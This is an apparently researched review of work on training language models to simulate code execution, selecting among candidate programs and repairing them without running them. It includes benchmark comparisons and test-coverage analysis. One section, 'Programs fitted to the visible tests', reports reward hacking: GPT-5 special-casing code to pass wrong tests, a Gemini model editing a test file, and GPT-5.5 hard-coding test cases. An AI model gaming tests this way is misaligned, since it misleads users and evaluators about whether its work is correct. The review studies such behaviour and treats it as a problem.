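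C(n − i, k − 1) is the number of groups in which program i ranks first. The five programs above form 10 groups of three. The top-ranked program comes first in 6 of them, the second-ranked in 3 and the third-ranked in 1. If the tie-break puts B ahead of D, the score is (6 + 1)/10, or 70%. If it puts D ahead of B, the score is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%. The average of the two is 55%, compared with 40% for a single program and 90% for selection by real execution. The difference between 90% and 55% is the simulation gap, the accuracy lost by simulating programs instead of running them.

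In their experiments, Maimon and colleagues drew 20 programs for each problem and simulated each program five times on each public test.

### Teaching a model to predict outputs

Selecting among candidates needs a better simulator than the released CWM. *Debugging Code World Models* (2026) found that CWM predicted 85.0% of outputs correctly on CruxEval-O, a set of short Python functions, and 91.4% on HumanEval. It predicted 57.7% correctly on its own longer and more intricate programs for DMC.

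Maimon and colleagues began their training with records of real code execution. They collected about 30 million Python functions from public repositories and 35,000 model-written solutions to CodeContests problems. They ran the contest solutions on the tests that came with the problems, and the other functions on inputs produced by a language model and by random variation. They recorded how the variables changed line by line and excluded records with more than 10,000 events.

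Next, they had Qwen3-32B rewrite each record as an explanation in plain English. An explanation can skip unimportant detail, such as the individual steps of a long loop that reverses a string one character at a time. It also resembles the reasoning that language models already write. In the prompt, they told Qwen3-32B to follow the record strictly and warned that the code might have bugs and might not do what its names suggested.

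The researchers kept only explanations that ended with the right output, which left about 80 million for ordinary functions and 115,000 for contest solutions. The filter did not check the steps in between. One printed sample traces a function that finds the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. It describes a running total as "incrementally adding 1", although the total never changes, and still reaches the right answer.

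The models then learned to write such explanations when given a program and an input, and they also trained on ordinary reasoning examples from mathematics and coding. On CruxEval-O, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 68.0% accuracy with this training, compared with 37.5% when the explanations were left out. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 75.5%, compared with 48.5%.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on output prediction. The model received a contest program and an input, reasoned with no length limit, and earned a reward if it correctly predicted what the program would print. This stage had the largest effect on contest programs, raising CWM's score from 30.3% to 89.6% on one set of problems and from 38.4% to 89.2% on the other. The explanations still helped after this stage, by 4 to 5.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and by 9.3 to 13.5 points for the smaller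 one.

The roughly 143,000 examples for this last stage came only from correct programs, which Maimon and colleagues chose because all correct programs for a problem print the same output. This stage therefore never rewarded a model for predicting the incorrect output that a faulty program prints, which a checker must do to reject the program. Their evaluation included faulty programs in the same proportions as models write them, so the training carried over to some extent.

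A model trained both to solve problems and to predict outputs is slightly worse at predicting outputs than one trained only on prediction. On DMC, the CWM trained only on output prediction got 85.0% of outputs right, compared with 80.2% for the CWM trained on both tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 74.6% and 68.4%.

### Why the simulator does not see the answer

The simulation prompt contains a program and one test input but omits the expected output, because the model might copy it. If the model copied it for every program, all k programs would get full marks, and the random tie-break would make best@k no better than a single attempt. Occasional copying would do less damage, but the tie-break could still choose a failing program over one that passes.

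The prompt also leaves out the reasoning that produced the program, which describes what each line is supposed to do. In the Backspace problem, the model had misread the rule for an empty screen. A simulator given the rule might have applied it and overlooked the faulty condition. The model saw only the code, noted that it did not allow Backspace on an empty screen, and traced it to the wrong answer that the code produces.

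Some other systems give their checker much more information. The judge in *JURIST* (2026) reads the problem, the public tests with their expected outputs, and several candidate programs, then picks the program most likely to pass all the tests, including hidden ones. This lets it consider unusual inputs that the examples leave out. But it has to weigh everything in one judgment, and it isn't prompted to make a separate prediction for each program and test.

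*SolidCoder* (2026) gives the model the problem and the code in one prompt and asks it to choose a sample input, trace the program and report whether the logic is sound. *SolidCoder* then runs the code, so a biased trace does less harm than it would for Maimon and colleagues, who have no later run to correct it.

### Gains over a single attempt

Maimon and colleagues report in their introduction that a model gains up to 5.5 points by checking its own programs, but in their results section they report a gain of 2 to 8 points over an ordinary single attempt. Both figures are for the same procedure, so their upper limits conflict. They don't specify with either figure which model, set of problems or number of programs it refers to.

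The pass rates of their models suggest where a gain of 8 points could arise. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) points out that selection can't do better than pass@k, because it can only choose among programs the model has written. Choosing by public tests alone will usually do a little worse, since some programs pass the public tests but fail the private ones.

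For Qwen3-32B on DMC, running ten programs on the examples would 22.7% of the time replace a failing submission with one that passes them. About 79% of its programs that pass the examples are fully correct (44.7/56.3), so the gain would be around 18 percentage points (22.7 × 0.79). The table gives estimates calculated the same way for the other cases where both rates are available.

| Model and set | One attempt | Estimate for best of ten, by running the examples | At least one of ten correct |
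|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DMC | 44.7% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, LCB-IO | 58.6% | 72.0% | 72.2% |
| CWM RL, DMC | 60.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% |
| CWM RL, LCB-IO | 61.0% | 67.5% | 69.2% |

The estimates are probably too high because they assume that a program that passes the examples is equally likely to be correct on every problem. Such a program is probably less likely to be correct on hard problems.

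For CWM RL on LCB-IO, even perfect selection from ten programs would add only 8.2 points, and running the examples would add about 6.5. The jointly trained CWM that checked its own programs may have somewhat different pass rates, but it is unlikely to have gained 8 points on that set by simulation. If the 8-point gain is right, it more plausibly comes from DMC or from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Gains of 2 to 5.5 points are consistent with both statements.

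Maimon and colleagues note that CWM did better with best@10 than with a single run of their repair procedure. That single run solved 63.2% of DMC and 62.3% of LCB-IO, so the best@10 scores must be higher than these.

These gains could come from having several responses to choose from, whatever the rule for choosing. To test this, the researchers compared best@k with a rule that ignores the examples and submits the shortest response. The rule comes from *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on four reasoning models. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, the response with the shortest reasoning out of 20 was right more often than a random one, by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average. The rule also saves compute, because the other responses can stop as soon as the first one finishes its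 reasoning.

This makes it a strong baseline, but best@k with simulation beat it. The examples therefore supplied information that response length did not.

### A separate checker and the simulation gap

One model can check programs that another model wrote. Maimon and colleagues used the CWM trained only on output prediction to check programs by Qwen3-32B. It correctly predicted 86.1% of their outputs on the public tests in one try, and 91.4% in at least one of five tries. Selecting programs with this checker worked well on both sets of problems, and nearly as well as selecting them by actually running the code.

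The researchers call the simulation gap minor, and they plot it without giving a number. They found similar results when the same checker ranked programs written by Qwen3-4B and by CWM RL. The gap was larger when the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model both wrote and checked its programs. It shrank when a second copy, trained only on output prediction, did the checking. Small models may not have enough capacity to learn both tasks well.

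A checker that gets about one output in seven wrong can still choose well, because it needs to confirm only one passing program. Suppose that three of ten programs pass a problem's only example and the checker confirms each of these with 86% probability. It would almost never reject all three. If it wrongly confirmed 5% of the failing programs, the submitted program would pass the example about 90% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt. If it wrongly confirmed half of the failing programs, the pass rate would fall to about 44%.

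This calculation treats the errors on different programs as independent. But ten programs by one model may share a misreading, and a checker that misjudges one of them could misjudge them all. The small gap that Maimon and colleagues observed suggests that their checker did not often confirm failing programs, although they did not measure this directly.

### From AlphaCode to selection without running code

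Checking candidate programs against the examples predates reasoning models. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for each contest problem, ran them on the example tests and discarded those that failed. Thousands could remain, so the system ran them on more inputs and grouped those that produced the same outputs. It then submitted up to ten programs, starting with one from the largest group.

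The largest model solved 21.0% of the validation problems in CodeContests this way with 1,000 programs per problem, and 34.2% with a million. When the developers picked ten programs at random without filtering, drawing more programs did not help. Even with filtering and grouping, the system scored far lower than it would have by always picking a correct program when it had one.

Later methods still ran the candidates but relied less on the examples. One approach compares what the programs do on the same inputs and favors behavior that many of them share. Chen and colleagues combined this with model-written tests, as did several later systems. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) counts passed tests exactly as best@k does, but runs the programs and uses tests the model wrote. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*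 (2026), all the methods chose among 18 programs without access to the public tests, to keep the comparison fair. Such experiments measure how well a system does without the examples, so they can't show how much the examples add.

Other recent systems don't run the candidate programs. Singh (2026) explains that majority voting, the usual alternative, is hard to apply to code because it needs answers that match exactly, and two correct programs seldom do. Singh's method, V1, instead has the model that wrote the candidates compare them in pairs.

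Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, ask a model several times whether each program is correct and choose the program it approves most often. The model reads the problem and may trace the program, test edge cases or look for counterexamples, but it doesn't have to check the examples. Before training, about 78% of the programs it approved were correct. Reinforcement learning on about 160,000 labeled programs raised that to about 89%, and the model continued to approve about 96% of correct programs.

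In Zhang and colleagues' full system, 16 parallel threads each write a program, check it and revise it for up to 16 rounds. The system then submits one program, which was correct as often as at least one of 16 ordinary attempts by the underlying model. Some of that gain came from revision, so the result doesn't measure selection alone. In preliminary experiments, adding checks against unit tests improved the results further, so even a well-trained judge could still benefit from test results.

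Selection by a model's own judgment is often much weaker than that. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that GPT-5.4-mini produced a correct candidate on 54.7% of problems but selected one on only 41.9%. This was 36% of the possible gain over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt succeeded about 35% of the time. Using a stronger model from another company as the judge raised the result by 3.5 points, while using a weaker judge lowered it by 2.3. Majority voting did not help because the problems had diverse answers.

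A public test makes checking easier than this. Because the problem's author has supplied the correct output, the checker only has to predict what a solution prints for one small input, not decide whether the whole solution is right. That may be why a CWM with 32 billion parameters could serve as a useful checker after training on this narrow task.

### What the checking costs

DMC problems have about 1.6 public tests on average. If the model simulates each program once per test, choosing among ten programs takes ten long responses to write them and about 16 more to simulate them. Maimon and colleagues needed 5,640 programs and about 46,000 simulations for their measurements on DMC.

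They do not report the length of a simulation. In Zhang and colleagues' system, each verdict took about 10,000 tokens. At that length, 16 simulations would use about 160,000 tokens, nearly as many as ten responses as long as o3-mini's on LiveCodeBench Pro. Zhang and colleagues' full system used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. Running ten programs on one or two small examples takes seconds and uses no tokens.

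The model could write far fewer programs by checking each one against the examples as soon as it is finished and writing another only if that one fails. If the programs are actually run, this is as accurate as writing all ten and choosing at random among those that pass. On DMC, Qwen3-32B would write an average of three to four programs per problem under either of the two spreads of difficulty considered earlier. Most of those programs would be for problems where all ten attempts fail.

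On such problems, switching models may be better than continuing to sample. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) notes that using much more computation often improves results only slightly. It proposes starting with a cheap model and passing a problem to a stronger one when the first seems unlikely to have solved it.

A reliable check also affects which model is worth using. In *The Larger the Better?*, Hassid and colleagues compared Code Llama models, which are older and do not reason before answering. One answer from the 70-billion-parameter model took about ten times as much computation as one from the 7-billion-parameter model. With the same total computation, the small models did better on HumanEval and MBPP, by 5 to 15 points when that total was small. However, a problem counted as solved if any answer passed the grading tests, so the comparison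 assumed that a correct answer would always be selected if there was one. When the researchers removed the tests and ranked the small model's answers by the probability a language model assigned them, the top-ranked answer was worse than a single answer from a larger model.

### When to run the code instead

For a contest problem, running the code is better than simulating it whenever a sandbox is available, because running it is faster, uses almost no compute, and gives the true output. Simulation is weakest at heavy calculation, such as multiplying large numbers or computing logarithms, which a computer does instantly. Predicting the output also gives no reliable estimate of how long the program would take to run.

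Training a simulator also takes a lot of compute. Maimon and colleagues used 128 H100 chips for about 20 hours to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model, and typically 192 for reinforcement learning on CWM. That much compute would not be worth using just to avoid running short Python programs. But because such programs are easy to run, the researchers could compare simulation with real execution.

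They expect simulation to be useful where execution is slow, risky or difficult to set up. A program may be incomplete or depend on software that is hard to install. Some runs on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, take up to nine hours.

In *MLE-World* (2026), an agent writes four programs for a machine-learning experiment, and a trained model predicts whether each will finish normally, whether it will produce a submission file, and what score it will get. The agent selects the program with the best predicted score. This resembles best@k, but the choice depends entirely on the prediction because there is no example with a known output to compare against.

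It is unknown whether the small simulation gap would carry over to such work, because Maimon and colleagues tested only single-file programs that read and print text. They leave full software repositories to future research. A model that can trace a 30-line loop may do much worse when the output depends on several libraries, a database or hours of numerical training. Where a real run is possible but slow or expensive, a model could still reduce the number of runs by simulating the candidates to choose which one to try first.

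## Can a model repair its own program when an example fails?

A model that finds a wrong output while tracing its program can try to correct the program instead of discarding it. Maimon and colleagues trained CWM to do this without running any code. The trained model repaired about half of the first drafts that failed a public test. It solved 63.2% of DMC in a single run, compared with 60.8% for CWM RL, which answers once. Choosing among ten separate programs worked better than either.

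### How Self-RLEF works

The method builds on RLEF, or reinforcement learning from execution feedback, in which Gehring and colleagues trained models to revise programs after seeing real test results. In Self-RLEF, the model predicts those results itself. A run has three steps:

1. The model reads the problem, including the public tests, and writes a program.
2. In a new prompt that contains only the program and one test input, the model works out what the program would print. It does this separately for each public test.
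3. Another prompt shows the model the problem, the program, and the input, expected output and predicted output of each test. The model either submits the program or writes a corrected one.

A corrected program goes back to step 2. The run ends when the model submits or has written ten programs.

Because each prompt starts afresh, the simulation step never includes the expected output, and the text stays short however many repairs the model makes. The model could make at most one repair per problem during training but up to nine during testing. However, step 3 shows only the latest program, so the model can't see which corrections it has already tried. In RLEF, the prompt keeps every earlier program and its results.

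In the Backspace problem, the model's first program ignored the key on an empty screen, so it would print NO for all four pairs of strings. The model predicted a list of NOs, but with more than four lines. An exact comparison would mark this prediction as wrong. It still led to the right verdict, because the expected output begins with YES. In step 3, the model noticed the mismatch, reread the rule and removed the faulty condition, which left two lines in the inner loop:

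```python
updated.add(text + letter) # type the letter
updated.add(text[:-1])     # press Backspace instead
```

In Python, slicing off the last character of an empty string gives an empty string, so the second line now handles the Backspace that does nothing. The model simulated the new program, predicted the expected output of YES, NO, NO, YES, and submitted the program.

### Real outputs in training, predicted outputs in use

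During training, Maimon and colleagues ran the programs and put the true outputs into step 3, because a model's predictions are often wrong early in training and they feared it would learn to ignore unreliable feedback. They also considered switching to predicted outputs partway through. Preliminary tests showed no noticeable difference, so they switched only after training, which was simpler. The model learned to predict outputs in a separate task, which made up about a quarter of its training samples.

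As a result, the model never practiced handling false feedback. A similar CWM model mispredicted about one output in five on DMC, so the Self-RLEF model probably received a fair amount of false feedback in the tests.

Step 3 also receives only the predicted output, without the trace that led to it. The trace could show where a program goes wrong, but in the researchers' early experiments, including such detailed feedback made training harder to stabilize.

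### Gains over ordinary training

The table compares Self-RLEF with CWM RL and with a version of the loop that uses real outputs in the tests as well.

| Set and measure | CWM RL | Self-RLEF | Same loop, real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMC, pass@1 | 60.8% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| DMC, pass@10 | 76.0% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| DMC, public pass rate | 74.7% | 82.5% | 86.1% |
| LCB-IO, pass@1 | 61.0% | 62.3% | 63.8% |
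| LCB-IO, pass@10 | 69.2% | 71.9% | 72.8% |
| LCB-IO, public pass rate | 82.9% | 87.1% | 88.5% |

Self-RLEF clearly reduced the number of submissions that failed the examples. Its public pass rate was 7.8 points higher than CWM RL's on DMC and 4.2 points higher on LCB-IO. The share of fully correct programs rose by only 2.4 and 1.3 points. The 1.3-point gain is weak evidence, because differences of about a point mean little in these measurements. Using real outputs instead of predicted ones added another 2.1 points on DMC and 1.5 on LCB-IO, so prediction errors lowered the results by about as much as the method improved them.

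Maimon and colleagues also compared the first draft with the final submission for each DMC run:

| First draft and final submission | Public tests | Private tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 16.3% | 31.8% |
| Draft fails, submission passes | 17.0% | 10.4% |
| Draft passes, submission fails | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| Both pass | 65.5% | 52.8% |

Much of the gain from repair made up for the weaker first drafts noted earlier. Those drafts passed the public tests 66.7% of the time, 8 points below the submissions of CWM RL, which had ordinary training, and repair added 15.8 points. For fully correct programs, the drafts started 3 points behind and repair added 5.4. The drafts may have been weaker because time spent on output prediction left the model less practice at solving problems.

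Repair also broke about one in twelve of the correct drafts (5.0 of 57.8 points). At most 1.2 of those points came from programs that ended up failing a public test. In the other cases, the model replaced a correct program with one that still passed the public tests but failed a private test. False alarms probably caused many of these losses, since a model that had predicted the right outputs would have had little reason to change the program.

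Allowing more repairs helped Self-RLEF a little. It solved 61.5% of each set with a limit of three turns, and raising the limit to ten added 1.7 percentage points on DMC and 0.8 on LCB-IO.

### The same loop without training

The loop made untrained models worse, lowering Qwen3-32B's pass@1 by 10.6 points on DMC and 20.1 on LCB-IO. In the responses, Maimon and colleagues saw models make poor predictions and fail to use feedback.

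To lose 20 points, Qwen3-32B must have replaced many correct programs with wrong ones, or failed to submit them in the required form. Ignoring feedback wouldn't be enough to cause that drop, because a model that always submitted its first draft would score about the same as it does with an ordinary prompt. Giving Qwen3-32B the real outputs of its programs, instead of having it predict them, would show how much of the drop came from its predictions, but the paper reports no such test.

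Accurate outputs would probably not have been enough to produce a repair. Gehring and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, before any training in repair, often returned the same program even after receiving real test results that showed its errors.

### Repair from real test results

In RLEF, a model has up to three attempts at a problem. After each attempt, the system runs the program on the public tests. If any test fails, the system shows the model the results and prompts it for another program. The table shows how often each model solved problems in the CodeContests test set when it wrote up to three programs and submitted one.

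| Model | Three independent programs | One program, revised up to twice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with RLEF | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with RLEF | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

Without RLEF training, revising a program worked about as well as starting again, but with it, revising was better by 6.3 points for the small model and 9.8 points for the large one. The training made the small model worse at writing independent programs but improved the large one, so learning to repair programs doesn't always weaken this ability.

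Two controls suggest that the trained models used the content of the feedback. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with test results from an unrelated problem, the models repaired their programs less reliably. The researchers also trained a small model without any test results, only asking it to try again. It solved 10.9% of the test problems, compared to 16.0% with feedback, and did no better than a model trained to answer once.

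In one of their examples, the task was to find the largest remainder from dividing a by b, where both numbers lie between l and r and b is no larger than a. For l = 8 and r = 26, the trained 70B model's first program printed 13, half of r, but the correct answer was 12. After execution feedback showed the mismatch, the model wrote a program that tried every possible b. The method was right, but one test had an r of nearly a billion, and the model was told that its program took too long. Its third program set b to just over half of r where possible and passed every test.

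Self-RLEF could easily miss the fault in the second program because it compares only outputs, and a model might work out the correct answer by reasoning without noticing how long the loop would run.

Training can also discourage harmful repairs. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) first taught a 7-billion-parameter model to predict outputs, then gave it faulty programs, each with a public test that the program failed. A repair earned a reward only if it passed that test and every test the old program had passed. After further training with tests written by the model, the system averaged 34.66% pass@1 on four benchmarks, compared with about 25% for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family that answered once. The paper's main results cover the whole system, so the effect of this reward alone is unclear.

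Stronger models can repair programs without special training. *DEPRO* (Parvez, Imran and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 100 faulty programs that people had submitted to Codeforces. The prompt included the problem and its sample test, but the only information about the failure was the verdict "wrong answer". GPT-5 needed 1.8 attempts on average, compared with 3.68 for the people who wrote the programs.

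The team then built a system that searches for an input on which the faulty program's output differs from that of a slow, simple solution written by GPT-5, and gives GPT-5 that input and both outputs. GPT-5 fixed all 13 programs, with 64% fewer attempts than before. This is weak evidence for the value of a failing test, because the team had chosen programs on which GPT-5 had needed at least two attempts. Repeating the task on such programs would probably take fewer attempts even without new information. Because people wrote the programs, the result is also weak evidence about whether a model can correct its own misreadings.

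Models can sometimes improve their programs without seeing a test. In an exploratory experiment, Hadhoud and colleagues gave four open-weight models only the judge's verdict on their contest programs, and the models solved more problems after revising their code.

### Prompting a model to simulate the samples

Some systems use prompts alone to get models to simulate sample inputs. In *CODESIM*, Islam, Ali and Parvez (2025) had a model plan a solution, trace the plan on a sample input and revise it if the result was wrong. The model then wrote a program, and the system checked it by running it on all the samples rather than relying on the model's simulation. If the program failed a sample, the model traced it on that input to find the mistake and tried to fix it.

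With GPT-4, CodeSim solved 29.1% of CodeContests problems, compared with 12.1% for a single direct answer. But MapCoder, an earlier system that repairs programs without simulating them, solved 28.5%, just one fewer of the 165 problems, with a similar number of tokens. With GPT-4o on HumanEval, removing both of CodeSim's simulation steps lowered the score from 95.1% to 92.1%, or by about five problems.

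*You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code* later confirmed that the whole CodeSim system beats a direct answer. On 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems, CodeSim raised GPT-5 mini's score from 40.8% to 64.2% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 60.4% to 74.6%. Both models used minimal reasoning effort, and CodeSim used about 28 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

It is less certain how much simulation contributes. The same work tested a system that plans a solution, then traces the code on inputs it invents, without running anything. With GPT-5 mini on 37 hard problems, each attempted three times, planning alone solved 48.65% (54 of 111 attempts). Adding one round of simulation gave 47.75% (53 attempts), and two rounds gave 49.55% (55 attempts).

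The results in *SolidCoder* suggest the opposite. Removing the step in which GPT-4o traces its new program on a sample input cut the system's CodeContests score from 77.0% to 64.0%. Replacing real runs of the model's own tests with text-based tracing cut the score from 77.0% to 69.1%. CodeSim, which has neither feature, scored 72.7% in the same comparison, higher than both reduced versions, so the drops don't measure what each step adds on its own.

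Prompted simulation can also fail because the prompt already gives the verdict. In one CodeSim record, the prompt included the log of a failed test with large numbers. The model, either GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3 Flash, listed the program's steps but never calculated the output. It concluded that the code was wrong because the tests "were reported as failing", so its simulation didn't show where the mistake was. In Self-RLEF, the model has to predict the output before it sees the expected one.

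### Why choosing among ten programs did better

A single Self-RLEF run could include up to ten programs, yet it solved fewer problems than best@10. Maimon and colleagues suggest that the model explored too little, because it kept correcting one solution instead of trying others. They also note that it often stopped early, averaging 3.33 turns. That count probably includes the final decision to submit, so the average run contained only two or three programs.

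The number of programs may not explain the whole difference. CWM RL's pass@1 on DMC is 60.8% and its pass@5 is 72.8%. Each extra attempt adds no more to the pass rate than the one before, so pass@3 must be at least halfway between them, at 66.8%. Even with real outputs, the repair loop solved 65.3%. The comparison somewhat favors independent programs, because pass@3 counts a problem as solved if any of the three programs is correct, without requiring anyone to pick the correct one.

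False alarms, in which the model rejects a correct program, also do more harm in a repair loop. When a model chooses among ten programs, a false alarm often doesn't matter because the model may confirm another correct one. In Self-RLEF, the model rewrites the rejected program and cannot return to it.

Including a failed program in the prompt can make the next attempt worse. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested three models of at most 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases in which eight earlier programs had all failed the public tests. Each model then wrote four more programs under several conditions. The models solved 26 cases when they started afresh, 8 when shown only the failed program, 26 when also given facts from running it, and 11 when given general advice in the same format instead of those facts. Real test results therefore offset the harm of seeing the old program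 but gave no overall advantage over a fresh start. Larger models may behave differently.

The RLEF results show that repair can beat independent attempts when a model has been trained for it and receives accurate feedback. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a larger advantage on a related task, writing formal specifications for 75 contest problems. With up to 16 calls to a trained model, repair guided by a compiler and a judge succeeded on 82.7% of the problems, compared with 61.3% for independent attempts.

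A model can also combine the two approaches by making a few repairs and then starting again. Gehring and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of programs, their trained models did best with up to five attempts per run, and allowing ten didn't improve results further.

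## How much does passing the examples say about correctness?

In Maimon and colleagues' results, about 72% to 81% of the programs that passed the public tests were fully correct, depending on the model and problem set. Full correctness rose by only about 0.3 to 0.5 points for each point gained on the public tests, which is less than those percentages might suggest.

### What a public point is worth

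The table compares Self-RLEF, in which a model checks its program against the examples and repairs it, with CWM RL, which was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and answers once. The last column is the gain in fully correct programs divided by the gain in public pass rate.

| Set and source of the outputs | Gain in public pass rate | Gain in fully correct programs | Return per public point |
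|---|---|---|---|
| DMC, simulated | 7.8 points | 2.4 points | 0.31 |
| DMC, real | 11.4 points | 4.5 points | 0.39 |
| LCB-IO, simulated | 4.2 points | 1.3 points | 0.31 |
| LCB-IO, real | 5.6 points | 2.8 points | 0.50 |

The LCB-IO returns are rough. If the 1.3-point gain were off by up to one point, the return could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.55. A comparison within one model gives the DMC figure some support. Between its first drafts and its final submissions, the Self-RLEF model gained 15.8 points on the public tests and 5.4 points of full correctness, a return of 0.34.

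A program counts as fully correct here if it passes the private tests. Maimon and colleagues do not specify whether these include the public tests, but including them would hardly change the ratios, because a program that fails a public test will usually fail other tests too.

Many repaired programs were still wrong. On DMC, repair got a failing program to pass the examples in 17.0% of runs but produced a fully correct program in only 10.4%, so at most 61% of the programs repaired to pass the examples were correct. That is below the average for all programs that pass the examples, probably because the problems where first drafts fail tend to be harder.

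Repair also broke some correct drafts, which lowered the return further. The return was higher with real outputs, which cause few false alarms.

The gain in full correctness per point of public pass rate also depends on how a model raises that pass rate. On DMC, CWM RL's public pass rate was 13.9 points higher than the released CWM's, and its full correctness was 11.8 points higher, a ratio of 0.85. Its RL training used problems from the same collection as DMC and rewarded only programs that passed every test. On LCB-IO, which comes from a different collection, the ratio was 0.31, no better than with simulation and repair.

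### What the examples leave out

The one or two examples in a typical problem have to be small enough for a person to follow, so they rarely include unusual cases and almost never test speed.

The unusual case that a program gets wrong can be narrow. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that passed every official test for a USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) problem despite having a bug. The task was to construct a list of numbers that satisfied given minimums and maximums. The program used zero to mean that a position had no minimum, but zero was also a legal minimum. When asked for a single number with a minimum of 0, the program wrongly reported that no solution existed.

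The repaired Backspace program is too slow for long strings. The longest string in its example has six letters, but the problem allows up to 100,000 and sets a time limit of two seconds. The program stores every string that could be on the screen. If all the letters typed are different, it stores 13 strings after five letters and 317,811 after all 26 letters of the alphabet. A long string of varied letters would fill any computer's memory.

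Simulating the example could not have exposed this fault, because the program handles a six-letter string almost instantly. Maimon and colleagues present the program as a successful solution. If it passed the private tests, those tests contained no long string of this kind.

### Wrong programs that pass larger test sets

Even hundreds of tests can miss a wrong or slow program. When Li and colleagues built CodeContests, they took 50 problems that a small version of AlphaCode had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. They did the same for two older collections.

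| Test set | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, before adding tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, as released | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The added tests caught most wrong answers but far fewer slow programs. One reason is that Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, so Li and colleagues could not collect the large tests or base new ones on them.

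These rates are old and probably overstate the problem for current models. The small AlphaCode model sampled up to a million programs per problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass the tests. The 46% combines 4% of programs that were wrong with 42% that were slow, but later papers quote it inaccurately. Zou and colleagues call it a false-positive rate of nearly 50%, and *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the share of programs that were correct but slow.

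He and colleagues explain why random tests miss slow programs. Suppose a program must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root, and it walks each path separately. The work grows roughly as n log n in a random tree with n nodes, because the paths are short, but as n² in a tree that forms a single chain. A random generator will almost never produce a chain, so the slow method passes.

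Newer test sets have the same weakness. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's private tests and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode. There, 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of the programs for hard problems failed. LeetCode problems require a function instead of a program that reads text, so these rates do not apply directly to LCB-IO.

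*CodeHacker* (2026) reports that the tests in TACO, a large collection of contest problems, reject about 84% of wrong programs on ordinary problems. That figure excludes the 18% of TACO's test inputs that broke the problems' own rules. *OJBench* (2025) found that every model it tested scored lower as the number of tests grew, including strong reasoning models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 20 or 60 private tests can miss faults, one or two examples will miss many more.

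### Programs fitted to the visible tests

A model can also pass a test by writing code for that test alone. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a benchmark of reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task without doing it properly. In one of its problems, some visible tests had wrong expected outputs, and GPT-5 added special logic to its program to pass them. In another session, a Gemini model edited the test file after its first attempt to run the tests failed.

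GPT-5.5 wrote the two special-cased programs described earlier in the opposite situation, where the test was right and the model's rule was wrong. In both situations, the model can tell only that its program's output differs from the test's expected output. Adding a special case removes the mismatch without establishing whether the rule or the test is wrong. If the rule is wrong, the program will then pass the example but fail the private tests.

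Special-casing probably explains little of the low return on public points, because Wu and colleagues found only two cases, both from GPT-5.5. Self-RLEF might encourage special-casing more, since the model sees the expected output just before it rewrites its program, but Maimon and colleagues do not report checking for it.

### Tests written by models

If one or two examples are too few, a model can write more. Inventing inputs is easy, but the model must also work out the correct output for each, which requires solving the problem at least for that input. A model that has misread a rule is likely to repeat the mistake in the expected output, so its faulty program passes the test and a correct one would fail.

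Even a low error rate in a model's tests can often make a correct program fail. If 90% of the tests are right and the errors are independent, a correct program has a 59% chance of passing a set of five. If only half are right, the chance is 3%.

Ma and colleagues, who made the LeetCode comparison, asked three open-weight models to write 50 tests for each problem, then checked the tests against a known correct solution and found that few were valid. The models' own programs passed these tests easily, but did much worse on official tests where those were available. The tests rejected every known wrong submission for only 11.3% of AtCoder problems. Generating random inputs and computing the outputs with a correct solution raised this to 23.4%.

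Adding more random inputs helps less and less, because similar tests catch the same faults. Ma and colleagues approximate the chance that n tests expose a wrong program as

detection rate ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^m, where m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here p is the average chance that one test exposes the fault, ρ is the average correlation between tests, and m is the number of independent tests that would be as useful as the actual set. If p is 20% and ρ is 0.1, 50 tests are as useful as about 8.5 independent ones and expose the fault 85% of the time. An unlimited number of tests would be as useful as 10 independent ones and expose it 89% of the time.

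Better tests need more varied inputs. He et al. have a language model write some small inputs directly and write programs that generate the rest. Some of these programs generate random inputs within the problem's limits, or inputs for each possible answer, such as YES and NO. They prompt the model to write others by imagining flawed solutions and the cases that would break them. They then run up to eight human-written solutions to get the expected outputs, and keep the results only if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Compared with existing tests, these tests raised the share of accepted programs that were correct by about 11 percentage points on average, and by up to 40 points on harder problems.

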